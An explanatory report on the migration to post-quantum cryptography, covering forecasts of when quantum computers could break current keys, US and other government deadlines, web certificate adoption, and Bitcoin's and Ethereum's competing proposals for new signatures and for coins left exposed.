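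The best machines of 2026 have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to Gershteyn and Alber, so the half-million-qubit design is more than 400 times larger. The gap is narrower for machines that use atoms as qubits. Cain and colleagues report that experimenters have run error-corrected calculations on up to 500 atoms and have held 6,100 atoms in place without computing with them.

There may be little warning before a quantum computer can break real keys. Babbush and colleagues expect progress to come in jumps as engineers overcome successive obstacles. If engineers solve all of a design's problems while the machine is still small, it may break a real 256-bit key soon after it breaks a 32-bit practice key. Babbush and colleagues also expect laboratories to publish less as they get closer, so the first sign of a working machine might be a theft on a blockchain.

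### The experts' answers

Mosca and Piani's latest survey, which gave a 28 to 49 percent chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years, is the most pessimistic of its seven editions for defenders. Half of the 26 experts chose roughly 50 percent or higher, according to Yellow. The upper figure rose from 31 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2024 (Mosca and Piani, 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*), then to 49 percent in the new edition. That edition is dated 9 March 2026, three weeks before Cain and colleagues published their atom-based design, so the next edition's estimate may be higher still.

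Other forecasts are no more precise. Project Eleven (2026), which sells quantum protection for digital assets and so benefits from concern about the threat, puts Q-day at 2033, with a fast case of 2030 and a slow case of 2042. A bank that started a seven-year migration in 2026 would finish three years after Q-day in the fast case and nine years before it in the slow case.

### The official dates

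In May 2022 President Biden's National Security Memorandum 10 set the goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible from federal systems by 2035. It required agencies to list their vulnerable systems but gave no date for replacing any particular one.

That September the NSA published a stricter schedule for national security systems, which include classified and many military networks. Software signing and ordinary networking equipment must use only the new methods by 2030, and web services, operating systems and specialised devices by 2033, according to *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, an online guide to the rules.

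NIST proposed its own dates in November 2024 in a draft, IR 8547, titled *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). The draft would deprecate methods with 112 bits of security after 2030, meaning that owners could still use them if they accepted the risk. It would disallow all quantum-vulnerable signatures and key exchange after 2035.

Those bits measure resistance to ordinary computers. RSA-2048 has 112, so the 2030 date applies to it. A 256-bit elliptic curve has 128 and would keep full approval until 2035, although on the same hardware a quantum computer could break it with half as many qubits as RSA-2048 requires, and in minutes instead of days.

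The draft also relaxed NIST's earlier plan to disallow 112-bit methods from 1 January 2031. NIST chose to deprecate them instead, so that owners could keep using them while they moved to post-quantum methods. IR 8547 was still a draft in June 2026.

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). It covers systems that the government classes as high-value assets and those where a breach of secrecy, accuracy or availability would have a high impact. These systems must use post-quantum key exchange by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. National security systems are exempt because they follow the NSA's schedule.

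The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises the agencies' spending, had 90 days to turn the order into instructions and took two. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), also called M-26-15, gave agencies 120 days, until about 22 October, to submit a plan. It sets out five phases:

1. Listing systems and planning, in 2026 and 2027.
2. Trials and early migrations, in 2027 and 2028.
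3. Key exchange for priority systems, from 2028 to 2030.
4. Signatures for the same systems, in 2031.
5. Everything else by 2035, depending on risk and on what companies have put on sale.

Systems that cannot run the new methods have priority for replacement. The memorandum allows agencies to use hybrids but describes them as "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

The table shows whom each deadline binds. The last column gives the chance, counting from the start of 2026, that Q-day comes before the deadline, based on the two curves Shaw fitted to the expert survey. The ten-year figure in the 2035 row comes from the survey itself, and the figures for earlier deadlines come from extending the curves back.

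| Systems | Deadline | Binding? | Chance that Q-day comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security, signing and networking | End of 2030 | Yes | 8–22% |
| US national security, web services and operating systems | 2033 | Yes | 19–39% |
| US civilian priority systems, key exchange | End of 2030 | Yes, on agencies | 8–22% |
| US civilian priority systems, signatures | End of 2031 | Yes, on agencies | 12–28% |
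| Other US civilian systems | 2035 | Yes, with exceptions for risk and supply | 28–49% |
| Federal contractors | End of 2030 | Not until a rule takes effect | 8–22% |
| Privately owned power, water, health and finance | None | No | – |

The executive order's deadline is less binding than one set in a law would be. The order applies only as far as Congress funds it, and it gives nobody a right to sue an agency that misses the date. Officials have until about 19 December 2026 to propose a purchasing rule for contractors, which they would then have to finalise. For critical infrastructure such as power and water, the order only directs agencies to help owners plan.

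The percentages also understate the danger to secrets. A personnel file that must stay private for ten years, sent on the last day before an agency's 2030 deadline, is safe only if Q-day comes after 2040. The survey puts the chance of an earlier Q-day at 51 to 70 percent.

Other governments chose similar dates. In March 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to finish planning by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and complete the work by 2035. EU member states agreed in June 2025 to begin by the end of 2026 and to protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and as much of the rest as feasible by 2035. Both are guidance and carry no penalties.

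### Web traffic moved and certificates did not

Google and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, both set themselves an earlier deadline of 2029, and the Ethereum Foundation set a deadline of its own. *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), an article from APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes how quickly opinion shifted. Until recently many people had assumed that a code-breaking machine would arrive by 2035, and Google was now urging everyone to move faster.

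Much web traffic already used post-quantum key exchange. Cloudflare reported that about 2 percent of its secure connections used it in March 2024, and in late October 2025 it reported that more than half of the traffic from human visitors did. But in October 2025, no certificate that browsers trust by default to prove a website's identity carried a post-quantum signature.

The two halves differ in how many parties must act. Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key exchange for its customers' sites in 2022, Chrome did so for desktop users in April 2024, and Apple followed with its new iPhone software in September 2025. Most website owners and visitors took no action. A browser and a server use the new method if both support it, and otherwise fall back to the old one. Each connection that uses the new method is protected at once, even if others have not upgraded.

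Before websites can use post-quantum certificates, certificate companies have to create new signing keys, usually inside special hardware, and browser and phone makers have to add those keys to the lists they trust. A site that installs a post-quantum certificate gains little while browsers still accept the old kind, because an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old one in the site's name. Sites are protected only once browsers refuse old certificates, which they can't do until nearly every site has switched.

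The size of the new signatures and keys is another obstacle. A typical secure connection carries two public keys and five signatures: one from the server, two in the certificate chain and two from public logs that record certificates. With today's elliptic curves, these take 448 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's main signature method, they take 14,724 bytes, more than six times what the new key exchange adds.

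Waiting is also easier to justify for certificates, because an attacker gains nothing by recording them now. But Moody and colleagues note that owners must switch off the old methods once a quantum computer can break them, and a site with no replacement ready could then no longer prove its identity.

### Whether a deadline speeds up a migration

Government deadlines had little effect on the web's change in key exchange. More than half of Cloudflare's human traffic had moved to the new method eight months before the executive order, and no official date applied to ordinary websites. The web changed because a few companies controlled both ends of the connection and the change required little of them.

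Federal agencies are a better test, because they had a distant target from 2022. The guide to the federal rules describes those years as a time when agencies were told to prepare but never when to finish. They listed their systems and identified those that would be too difficult or costly to migrate, yet the first phase of the 2026 plan is again listing and planning. The distant target was only one reason for the slow start, since NIST did not publish the first standards until August 2024.

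Past deadlines worked when whoever set them could also refuse service, as Chrome did with SHA-1 certificates. NIST could only withdraw its approval of SHA-1, and it extended its own date for some agencies. The planned contractor rule, which was not yet in force, would work more like Chrome's deadline because a company without approved products would lose federal sales. The guide expects large contractors to impose the same condition on their suppliers.

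Agencies may buy only cryptographic products that a government programme has tested, and testing takes around 18 months or longer. A maker that wants approval by the end of 2030 therefore has to submit its product by the middle of 2029, even if the queue does not grow. The executive order directs NIST to speed up the testing.

None of the official documents estimates when Q-day will come, but a deadline can be useful without an estimate. Two banks that read the survey differently may never agree that a joint upgrade is worth the cost, but if a regulator requires both to finish by 2030, each can expect the other to be ready. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports NIST's dates on similar grounds: "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

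The 2035 goal was a date for finishing the migration, but many people also expected that by that year a quantum computer would be able to break current cryptography. Anyone who mistook the goal for a forecast had a reason to wait.

A near date can also push owners towards methods that have had too little testing. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of NIST's additional signature contest until its designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, after an attack sharply reduced the work of recovering a key. M-26-15 requires *cryptographic agility* to limit the damage from such surprises. Agencies must keep the choice of algorithm in a configuration file, so that an administrator can replace a broken method without waiting for new software.

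## Bitcoin's dispute over quantum migration and frozen coins, 2024 to November 2026

Unlike a federal agency, Bitcoin has no administrator who can be told to change an algorithm, and none of the official deadlines apply to it. Its developers have drafted two proposals. BIP 360 would add a type of address that keeps the owner's public key off the blockchain until the coins move. BIP 361 would set a date after which the network no longer accepts today's signatures on their own, which could permanently freeze some coins.

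Both are still drafts. Quantum computers were the subject of about 5 percent of messages on the developers' main mailing list in 2024 and about 50 percent in early 2026, according to presidiobtc's *Bitcoin's Quantum Readiness*, a report published on GitHub.

### Counting the exposed coins

Bitcoin records coins as *outputs* rather than account balances. Each payment creates one or more outputs, which stay on the ledger until their owner spends them. Beast, Heilman and Duke (2024), in *Pay-to-Merkle-Root (P2MR)*, the text of BIP 360, sort outputs by whether an attacker can already read the public key. The key is visible in Taproot outputs and in the oldest type, pay-to-public-key (P2PK), which holds Nakamoto's coins. Most other types hide the key until the owner first pays from the address, so reusing an address exposes whatever it holds afterwards. Owners can also leak keys outside the blockchain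 by sharing an *extended public key*, from which software can work out many of a wallet's addresses.

Published counts of the bitcoin at risk from quantum theft differ by a factor of more than 600. Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset*, the text of BIP 361, estimated that over 34 percent of all bitcoin had a revealed public key on 1 March 2026. *Quantum vulnerability in Bitcoin*, published the month before by CoinShares, a company that sells bitcoin funds, concluded that only about 10,200 coins could disturb the market if they were stolen suddenly.

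| Count | Coins | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lopp and colleagues, March 2026 | About 6.8 million | Every coin whose public key is on the blockchain |
| presidiobtc, from a June 2025 analysis | About 6.5 million | The same, of which address reuse accounts for 4.5 million |
| CoinShares, February 2026 | About 1.6 million | P2PK outputs only |
| CoinShares, February 2026 | About 10,200 | P2PK outputs large enough to disturb the market |

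CoinShares leaves out reused addresses because their owners can easily fix the problem. That is reasonable, since much of the reuse comes from a few large custodians, which could move their coins to fresh addresses without any change to Bitcoin. But until they do, a thief with a capable quantum computer could take those coins.

The step from 1.6 million to 10,200 is weaker. Almost all P2PK coins are in 32,607 outputs of about 50 coins each, and CoinShares argues that a thief breaking them one at a time would need millennia. Cain and colleagues estimated ten days per key for a neutral-atom machine, which would need almost 900 years to break them all. Babbush and colleagues estimated nine minutes per key for a superconducting machine, which would need less than seven months. The low count therefore depends on the first machine being slow. Both estimates came out the month after CoinShares published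 its analysis.

Investors have drawn opposite conclusions from the estimates. The Block's *CoinShares says only 10,200 BTC face real quantum risk* reports that Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies cited Chaincode's higher estimates in January 2026, when he removed a 10 percent bitcoin holding from his model portfolio.

### BIP 360 and the hidden key

An owner can spend a Taproot output either by signing with the key that is already on the blockchain or by meeting one of several conditions that the owner fixed in advance with a *Merkle tree*. To build the tree, the wallet hashes each condition, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single 32-byte hash, the root, remains. To spend the coins by meeting a condition, the owner reveals that condition and the few hashes that others need to recompute the root.

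BIP 360 defines a new output type, pay-to-Merkle-root (P2MR), that keeps Taproot's script tree but removes the visible public key. The output shows only the tree's root, which is a hash, and a quantum computer gives no useful advantage in reversing a hash. The added data is small. A simple P2MR payment carries 135 bytes of signature data, compared with 66 for a Taproot payment signed with the visible key.

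Some older address types also hide the public key. Beast and colleagues want a new type because only Taproot's scripts contain spare instructions that a later soft fork can turn into a check for a post-quantum signature. Early drafts of BIP 360 specified such signatures. The July 2025 version cut the number of algorithms from three to two, and the current text leaves the signatures to a separate proposal.

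Without post-quantum signatures, P2MR has two gaps. An owner who reuses an address still exposes any coins left there, and every payment reveals an elliptic-curve key while it waits for a block. Beast and colleagues think the first quantum computers will probably be too slow to exploit the second gap. That is true of the atom-based design but not of Babbush and colleagues' faster one.

### SHRINCS and the price of larger signatures

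The leading candidate for the missing signature is SHRINCS, which researchers at the Bitcoin company Blockstream proposed in December 2025. Nick argues in *OP_CHECKSHRINCS* that hash-based signatures, the kind NIST chose as its fallback, are the practical near-term choice.

In the basic scheme, the signer prepares to sign one bit by picking two secret numbers and publishing their hashes. Revealing the first number signs a 0, and revealing the second signs a 1. Anyone can verify the signature by hashing the revealed number and comparing the result with the published hash. Signing both a 0 and a 1 with the same pair reveals both secrets and lets anyone forge either signature, so each key can safely be used only once.

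SHRINCS puts many one-time keys under a single 48-byte public key, and the wallet counts how many it has used. If the wallet loses count, for example after being restored from a backup, it can switch to a second method that needs no counting but produces much longer signatures. Signing two different payments with the same one-time key lets anyone who sees both forge a third.

In the original SHRINCS design, signatures started at 324 bytes and grew by about 16 with each use of the key, according to Blockstream's *Searching for SHRINCS parameters*. The first full specification, conduition's *SHRINCS* (2026), raised the minimum to 548 bytes in exchange for much faster operation. Signatures made with the backup method take 5,777 bytes. Because signatures grow with each use, owners would pay higher fees for reusing an address, the habit that exposes most of the vulnerable coins today.

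The effect on Bitcoin's capacity is easy to estimate. A block holds four million units of *weight*. A byte of signature data counts as one unit and any other byte as four. A payment with one input and two outputs needs about 550 units before anyone signs it, and P2MR adds roughly 40 bytes besides the signature and the key. That gives these limits for a block full of such payments:

| Signature | Signature and key, in bytes | Payments per block |
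|---|---|---|
| Taproot today | 64 | 6,500 |
| P2MR with today's signature | 96 | 5,800 |
| P2MR with SHRINCS, first use | 596 | 3,400 |
| P2MR with Falcon-512 | 1,563 | 1,900 |
| P2MR with ML-DSA-44 | 3,732 | 900 |
| P2MR with SHRINCS, backup method | 5,825 | 600 |

The Taproot row leaves out the key because it is already in the output. SHRINCS would therefore roughly halve the number of payments if wallets kept count, and cut it by nine tenths if they all used the backup method. presidiobtc expects somebody may propose larger blocks to make up for this, which would reopen the argument that split the network in 2017.

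Wallets will often lose track of their signature counter. *SHRIMPS* (jonasnick, 2026), a post by Jonas Nick of Blockstream, describes a companion scheme for owners who load one backup into several devices. Its signatures take about 2,564 bytes, less than half the size of those from the SHRINCS backup method. The developer Antoine Riard raised a related objection to the specification. Systems built on top of Bitcoin, such as the Lightning payment network, may keep copies of a key on many machines that cannot easily share a counter. These systems would need the long signatures, and Riard estimated that the money they hold back for fees would rise about 90-fold.

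SHRINCS also lacks the mathematical structure that lets several parties combine their signatures into one. Exchanges use that structure to split a key between machines, so that a thief who breaks into one machine gets nothing useful. In *Coinbase's Bitcoin Post-Quantum Requirements*, Ivezic (2026) compares the exchange's list of needs with SHRINCS and P2MR, and finds this kind of shared custody the hardest of these needs to meet.

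Blockstream tested a SHRINCS verifier in March 2026 on Liquid, a separate network linked to Bitcoin. In August the specification still had no security proof, and conduition warned against using it for real money. Bitcoin also needs at least one new output type before it can adopt SHRINCS safely.

### How long the move would take

Moving coins to a new address type takes one payment signed the old way, so the larger post-quantum signatures do not slow it down. The time needed depends on the number of unspent outputs. In *Downtime Required for Bitcoin Quantum-Safety*, Pont, Kearney and colleagues (2024) counted 186,676,874 of them in June 2024. They assumed that each takes 235 units of weight to spend and that everything in a block goes to a single new output, with no other overhead. About 17,020 outputs then fit in each block, so moving all of them would take 10,968 blocks, or 76 days if Bitcoin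 processed no other transactions. If the move used a quarter of each block, it would take 305 days.

This is a lower bound, since real owners would not merge their coins with strangers' coins to save space. But as a forecast it is too pessimistic, because it counts every output equally. presidiobtc notes that in May 2025 about 49 percent of outputs held less than 1,000 satoshis, while 97.75 percent of all bitcoin was in 5,267,653 outputs. It assumes a separate payment of about 678 weight units for each output, so 5,900 fit in a block. Moving nearly all the value would then take 6.2 days of full blocks, or three and a half weeks at a quarter of capacity. Most of the tiny outputs would never move, because at a fee of ten satoshis for every four weight units, moving one costs about 1,700 satoshis, more than it holds.

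Block space is therefore a small part of the problem. Ethan Heilman, who co-wrote BIP 360, and Chaincode both estimate that the whole migration would take seven years. Taproot took 22 months to go from a numbered proposal to activation, and adding the five years that BIP 361 would give owners after activation brings the total to almost seven years. If a signature proposal received its number at the start of 2027, took as long as Taproot, and activated together with BIP 361, the five years would end in late 2033. Based on the survey curves, the chance that Q-day comes before then is 19 to 39 percent.

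### BIP 361, phase by phase

Jameson Lopp, who wrote the essay that began the current dispute in March 2025, turned it into a draft that July with several others. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin's quantum migration plan forces the network to choose* dates its publication in the official collection of proposals to 14 April 2026. It cannot start until Bitcoin has a post-quantum signature. After that it has two phases:

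1. Phase A begins 160,000 blocks, about three years, after BIP 361 activates. Nodes reject any payment to an old address type. Owners can still spend coins from old addresses, but only to new ones, so the amount at risk can only shrink. Anyone with an old wallet can no longer receive money.
2. Phase B begins two years later. Nodes stop accepting an elliptic-curve signature by itself. An owner who has not moved must also supply a proof that a quantum thief could not produce.

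The plan originally had three phases. In the July 2025 version, *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal*, phase B made old signatures invalid, and an optional phase C would later let owners recover their coins by proving that they knew the wallet's *seed phrase*, the list of words from which it generates its keys. In *Corrections to BIP-0361 on rescue protocols*, conduition (2026) pointed out that nobody could deploy these two phases separately without a hard fork. A node that enforced phase B would reject every old signature, including those phase C was meant to allow, so adding phase C later would loosen the rules. The correction put the rescue into phase B from the start, and the proposal's editors merged it on 20 April, six days after publication.

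Most wallets built since 2012 derive their keys from one seed. In *hardened derivation*, the wallet produces each private key by hashing a parent key. A quantum computer could recover the private key of an exposed address, but it could not reverse the hash to find the parent key. The rescue therefore lets owners prove ownership by showing that they know the parent key.

Publishing the parent key would let others copy it, so developers are considering two ways to prevent theft. One is a zero-knowledge proof that the owner knows the parent key. According to presidiobtc, a prototype for wallets with seed phrases took less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The other is *commit and reveal*. The owner publishes a hash that ties the secret to one payment, waits for several more blocks, and then reveals the secret. A thief who copies the secret then has no earlier commitment of their own, which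 they would need to spend the coins.

Some wallets hold separately generated keys and no seed. Lopp doubted that their coins could be rescued, and conduition replied that they could, provided the public keys had never been exposed. Nobody has found a way to rescue P2PK outputs, because the thief would know everything the owner knows. Owners of these outputs would have to post a commitment before Q-day. Lopp and colleagues do not know how much of the bitcoin supply a rescue could cover, so nobody can yet say how many coins phase B would freeze.

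### What to do with coins that nobody moves

About 1.6 million P2PK coins, 8 percent of the supply, are the hardest case because many of their owners may be unable to move them. The options are to freeze the coins, let thieves take them, slow the theft, or decide nothing in advance.

Wuille, who discovered the signature bug behind BIP 66, supports a freeze if a code-breaking machine becomes a credible threat. Lopp's *Against Allowing Quantum Recovery of Bitcoin* (2025) quotes him as saying of the vulnerable coins, "Of course they have to be confiscated." Millions of coins would then be open to theft, and Wuille cannot see how a currency could keep its value. The loss would also fall on people who had moved their own coins in time. *Bitcoin developers are mostly not concerned about quantum risk*, a survey of leading developers' opinions, records that he sees no urgency but wants broken signatures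 disabled before such a machine exists.

Opponents regard a freeze as an attack on property. Nobody can tell a lost coin from one whose owner is still holding it, and CoinShares notes that coins untouched for years do sometimes move. Blockspace's *I'm against the proposal to burn quantum-vulnerable coins* objects to any large-scale human intervention in Bitcoin because Bitcoin was designed to avoid it. In a mailing-list reply to Lopp's essay, Suau (2026) held owners responsible for choosing to reuse addresses and then not to migrate. That describes many owners of reused addresses, but the software exposed P2PK and Taproot owners as soon as they received coins, even if they never reused an address.

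Lopp disputes the word "confiscation" because nobody would receive the coins. In the review of his *BIP draft* (jlopp, 2025), he told a critic that nobody can be forced to accept coins from vulnerable signatures. He wants to block only payments that nobody could distinguish from theft. The corrected phase B partly achieves this, because owners with a seed could still access their coins. The critics' charge of confiscation still applies to P2PK coins whose owners posted no commitment.

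One argument for letting thieves take the coins is that it requires no change to the rules about ownership. Hunter Beast, the lead author of BIP 360, argued that returning lost coins to circulation would depress the price only temporarily, and that patient holders should welcome it. A reviewer of Lopp's draft who posts as deficruncher compared quantum theft with mining. If several companies owned quantum computers that could break keys, each would break a key as soon as the coins were worth slightly more than the cost of doing so, because a rival might get there first. Competition would remove most of the profit.

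Murch, an editor of the proposals, objected to that comparison because Bitcoin pays miners to add blocks, whereas theft brings it no direct benefit. Pierre-Luc Dallaire-Demers, a co-author of BIP 361, added that the theft would only finance quantum computing. He expects the first useful machine to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion and its owners to look for a way to recover the money, with Bitcoin among the most profitable targets. Cruz (2025), also replying to Lopp's essay, feared that a free-for-all would turn into a mess.

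A compromise called Hourglass would limit how fast a quantum attacker could take P2PK coins. Nodes would accept only one spend of a P2PK output per block, so owners who turned up late could still spend their coins and the market would not receive them all at once. Members of the BIP 360 team proposed it. BIP 361 supports it for P2PK coins if it activates before phase B; otherwise those coins would freeze.

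The limit of one output per block would still let up to 7,200 old coins move each day, given 144 blocks a day and about 50 coins in each output. That is 16 times the number that miners currently create, and at that rate the 32,607 outputs would run out in about seven and a half months. Lopp and colleagues object that rival thieves would bid against one another for the single place in each block, so much of the stolen money would go to miners as fees. Someone who values miners' income might count this in the limit's favour, but honest owners would also have to outbid the thieves.

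Adam Back, who heads Blockstream, wants to build optional tools now without setting a deadline. *Quantum Threat to Cryptocurrencies* reports his argument that the Bitcoin community has agreed quickly in past emergencies and does not need to plan years ahead to force people to migrate. He expects the threat in 20 to 40 years, according to CryptoSlate's *Why Adam Backs thinks Bitcoin's 20-year quantum runway matters*. Matt Corallo, who found the most serious part of the 2018 bug, made a narrower argument in March 2025. Provoost (2025), in a mailing list reply, quotes him as wanting to add simple post-quantum signatures immediately and decide later whether to seize coins.

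Optional tools already exist or are on the way, and some work under Bitcoin's present rules. One of these, Quantum-Safe Bitcoin, requires the sender to search through billions of candidate transactions, which costs $75 to $200 in computing per payment. Wallets can also build a post-quantum condition into an output now, which would take effect if a later soft fork recognises it. *What Bitcoin's New Quantum-Resistant Transactions Mean for Holders* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the custody company Fireblocks presented a way to prepare quantum-resistant transactions without a network upgrade in December 2026.

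Back's approach avoids freezing anybody's money over a machine that may never exist, and it gives developers time to find shorter signatures. But it depends on how fast an emergency response could be. Chaincode's emergency playbook, as presidiobtc summarises it, would ban new vulnerable outputs in about the first month and activate a post-quantum signature in the sixth or seventh. In that time, one machine of the kind Babbush and colleagues describe could break the key of almost every 50-coin P2PK output. Past emergencies also never required every owner to act. Buterin has suggested reversing thefts afterwards on Ethereum, but Beast and colleagues reject that remedy as untenable for Bitcoin.

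Profession only partly predicts who supports a freeze. *How to resolve the matter of the Satoshi coins without a freeze* describes opponents of a freeze as investors too, with longer horizons than the institutions that hold bitcoin for clients. presidiobtc considers old coins the most likely cause of a permanent split, which the market would settle by preferring one chain's coins, as it did after the Bitcoin Cash split.

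### A bounty as a warning

BitMEX's researchers proposed a way to avoid freezing coins too early or too late, according to presidiobtc. Somebody creates an address for which no private key has ever been known, for example by deriving its public key from a hash, so that only a quantum computer could spend from it. Anyone may add money to the address. Every node automatically begins the freeze only if that money is spent, which would show that such a computer exists.

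The scheme assumes that whoever builds the first machine would prefer the bounty to secret theft. A public company probably would, because claiming a prize is legal and good publicity. A thief's choice would depend on the machine's speed. The atom-based design breaks about 36 keys a year, which would yield about 1,800 coins from ordinary P2PK outputs, so a bounty of 1,000 coins would be worth more than six months of theft. At nine minutes a key, a thief could take 8,000 coins a day and would have little reason to set off the alarm by claiming the bounty.

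Thieves who work out keys slowly also have better targets, such as the larger P2PK outputs and reused custodian addresses that still hold coins. Lopp and colleagues also warn that an attacker could secretly work out many keys, then spend all the coins those keys control weeks or months later. A freeze imposed after the theft was noticed would protect only the remaining coins.

The alternative is to watch for laboratory results. A BIP 361 reviewer, hayashi1225, suggested shortening the timetable to three months once someone demonstrates a fault-tolerant machine with more than 100 logical qubits. Because new algorithms keep changing how many qubits an attacker needs, presidiobtc advises against relying on a single qubit count. presidiobtc would look instead for low-error operations between logical qubits that keep working as the machine grows. Either test would work only if the laboratory published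 its results.

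## Ethereum's dated plan for new cryptography, 2026

Bitcoin's developers were still arguing in late 2026 about whether to set a date, but the Ethereum Foundation's protocol researchers had already chosen one. The Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026), posted on 7 September, set a goal of making the network quantum-resistant by December 2029 and advised planning for Q-day as early as 2030. Most node operators have followed past forks, so meeting that date depends mainly on how quickly the developers can finish the work.

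### Four things to replace

*Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* lists four parts of the system that a quantum computer could break:

1. **Validator signatures.** Validators sign their votes on blocks with an elliptic-curve scheme called BLS.
2. **Data commitments.** *Rollups*, cheaper payment networks built on top of Ethereum, store their data on it in large packages called blobs. A short value called a KZG commitment lets a node check any piece of a blob without downloading the rest.
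3. **Account signatures.** Owners sign payments with the same elliptic curve as Bitcoin users.
4. **Proof systems.** Many rollups process payments elsewhere and give Ethereum a zero-knowledge proof that they did so correctly. Many of these proofs rely on elliptic curves.

Rollups can replace their proof systems without a fork, and several already use proofs that rely only on hash functions. The other three need changes to Ethereum itself.

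KZG commitments depend on a secret number that nobody is supposed to know. Many people contributed randomness to it in a public ceremony, and it stays secret against conventional attacks if at least one of them was honest. However, the ceremony published elliptic-curve points made from the secret, and a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could compute the secret from them. Whoever had it could pass off false data as matching a commitment. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* wrongly states that the ceremony protects the commitments even against a quantum computer.

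*Post-Quantum Ethereum*, by the Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team, ranks ordinary accounts as the greatest risk because they hold the most value. An account's public key becomes visible with the first payment it sends, and the account normally keeps using the same address afterwards. The keys of exchanges and other large custodians rank second, followed by the keys that control upgrades to smart contracts. Validator keys rank last because they don't directly hold assets, but replacing them takes the most new engineering.

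Abandoned coins are a smaller problem for Ethereum than for Bitcoin. The Ethereum Foundation estimates that about 0.1 percent of ether is exposed and probably abandoned, compared with roughly 5 percent of bitcoin in early address formats. Its researchers therefore think leaving such coins alone is a more realistic option for Ethereum, but the community has not decided.

### Combining thousands of votes

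Ethereum relies heavily on a property of BLS signatures, which is that anyone can combine many of them into one 96-byte signature showing that all the signers signed. The combined signature is the same size for ten validators or ten thousand. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *snark aggregation*, no known post-quantum scheme can do this.

The Foundation's researchers have chosen a hash-based scheme called XMSS. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*, by Coratger, Wambsgans and colleagues, describes it in detail. Its basic part is a chain of hashes. The signer starts with a secret number, hashes it seven times, and puts the last value in the public key. To sign the number 5, the signer reveals the value after five hashes. A verifier hashes that value twice more and checks that the result matches the one in the public key.

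By itself this is unsafe, because anyone who sees the fifth value can hash it once to sign a 6. XMSS therefore turns each message into 46 numbers between 0 and 7, each with its own chain, and accepts them only if they add up to exactly 200. A forger who moves one chain forward has to move another one back to keep the total, which means reversing a hash. Few messages give a total of 200, so the signer mixes in fresh random data and tries again until one does. The designers chose 200 instead of the average total, 161, because it leaves the verifier 122 steps instead of 161.

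Each chain is safe to use only once, so a validator's key covers about four billion sets of chains, one for every twelve-second slot over the next 1,600 years. Validators choose the set by slot number, which avoids the counting problem that Bitcoin wallets would have with SHRINCS. But if a validator signed two different votes for the same slot, a forger would have enough information to imitate it. Operators who run a backup machine with the same key would have to prevent this.

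An XMSS signature takes about 3,100 bytes, so every node would have to receive about 31 megabytes for 10,000 signatures. The researchers' solution is a program called leanVM. Some nodes, called aggregators, use it to check a group of signatures and produce a short proof that all are valid. They then merge the proofs two at a time until one remains. Other nodes check only the final proof, along with a list of which validators signed.

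| Method | Data for 10,000 votes |
|---|---|
| BLS, combined (today) | 96 bytes |
| XMSS, sent separately | About 31 megabytes |
| XMSS, replaced by a proof | About 125 kilobytes |
| Lattice signatures, replaced by a proof | About 74 kilobytes |

The 125-kilobyte figure follows from the 250-fold compression that *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* gives as the goal. Coratger and colleagues report proofs of about 128 to 350 kilobytes, depending on the settings. The lattice figure comes from *Lattice-based signature aggregation*, by Nevado, Kim and Stopar, who put hash-based proofs at around 300 kilobytes but found them faster to check than lattice-based ones. Coratger and colleagues preferred hashes because they depend on simpler assumptions and because secure settings for lattice signatures are hard to choose.

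Speed may be a harder problem than size. On a fast consumer computer, leanVM processes about 1,000 signatures a second, so 10,000 would take ten seconds of a twelve-second slot. Ethereum has about a million validators, each voting once every 32 slots, or about 31,000 votes per slot. One machine would need half a minute to process those, so several would have to share the work. If every validator voted in every slot, the signatures would total more than three gigabytes per slot, and more than 80 machines would have to process them at once. The researchers' test networks have had only hundreds of validators. Nobody has decided who will pay the aggregators.

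### Accounts can switch one by one

Today Ethereum accepts a payment from an ordinary account only with an elliptic-curve signature. *EIP-8141* would add a type of transaction made up of steps called frames. In one frame, the account's own program checks that the owner approved the payment. In another, an account agrees to pay the fee, and a separate frame makes the payment. Because the account's program decides what counts as approval, an owner could replace the elliptic-curve check with a post-quantum one on their own. Developers would not need a new hard fork for each new kind of signature.

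Ethereum's next hard fork is Glamsterdam, and EIP-8141 is due in the one planned after it, Hegotá. Developers scheduled its first test network, *frames-devnet-0*, to switch to the new rules on 24 September 2026, with three of the clients that process transactions.

Adopting a new key doesn't make an account safer while the old key still works, because a thief could use the old one. A companion proposal, EIP-8151, would disable the old key once the account has its own program. Post-quantum signatures also take a lot of computation to check, so developers plan to add a built-in, low-fee way to verify them in a fork after Hegotá. Until then, early adopters would pay ordinary fees for every step of the check.

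### Validators have to switch together

Validators can't each choose a signature scheme, because every node must agree on which votes count. If half the validators still used BLS on Q-day, an attacker could forge their votes. The Ethereum Foundation therefore intends to test the validators' new cryptography thoroughly before it is used, and to introduce the vote signatures as part of one complete design.

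Under the plan, one fork would create a registry in which each validator records a post-quantum public key, and validators would start signing votes with these keys several forks later. Coratger and colleagues want this gap because registering is risky for operators, who must take their most sensitive keys out of offline storage and run a program for several hours to create the new ones. Each operator would also submit one test signature, since a faulty key might otherwise go unnoticed for years.

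The researchers suggest at most 16 registrations per block, to avoid overloading the network. A million validators would then need at least 62,500 blocks, or just under nine days. The limit would matter only if most operators waited until the last week. To discourage waiting, the researchers suggest extra rewards for registering early, then growing penalties, and finally removing validators without a new key from the voting.

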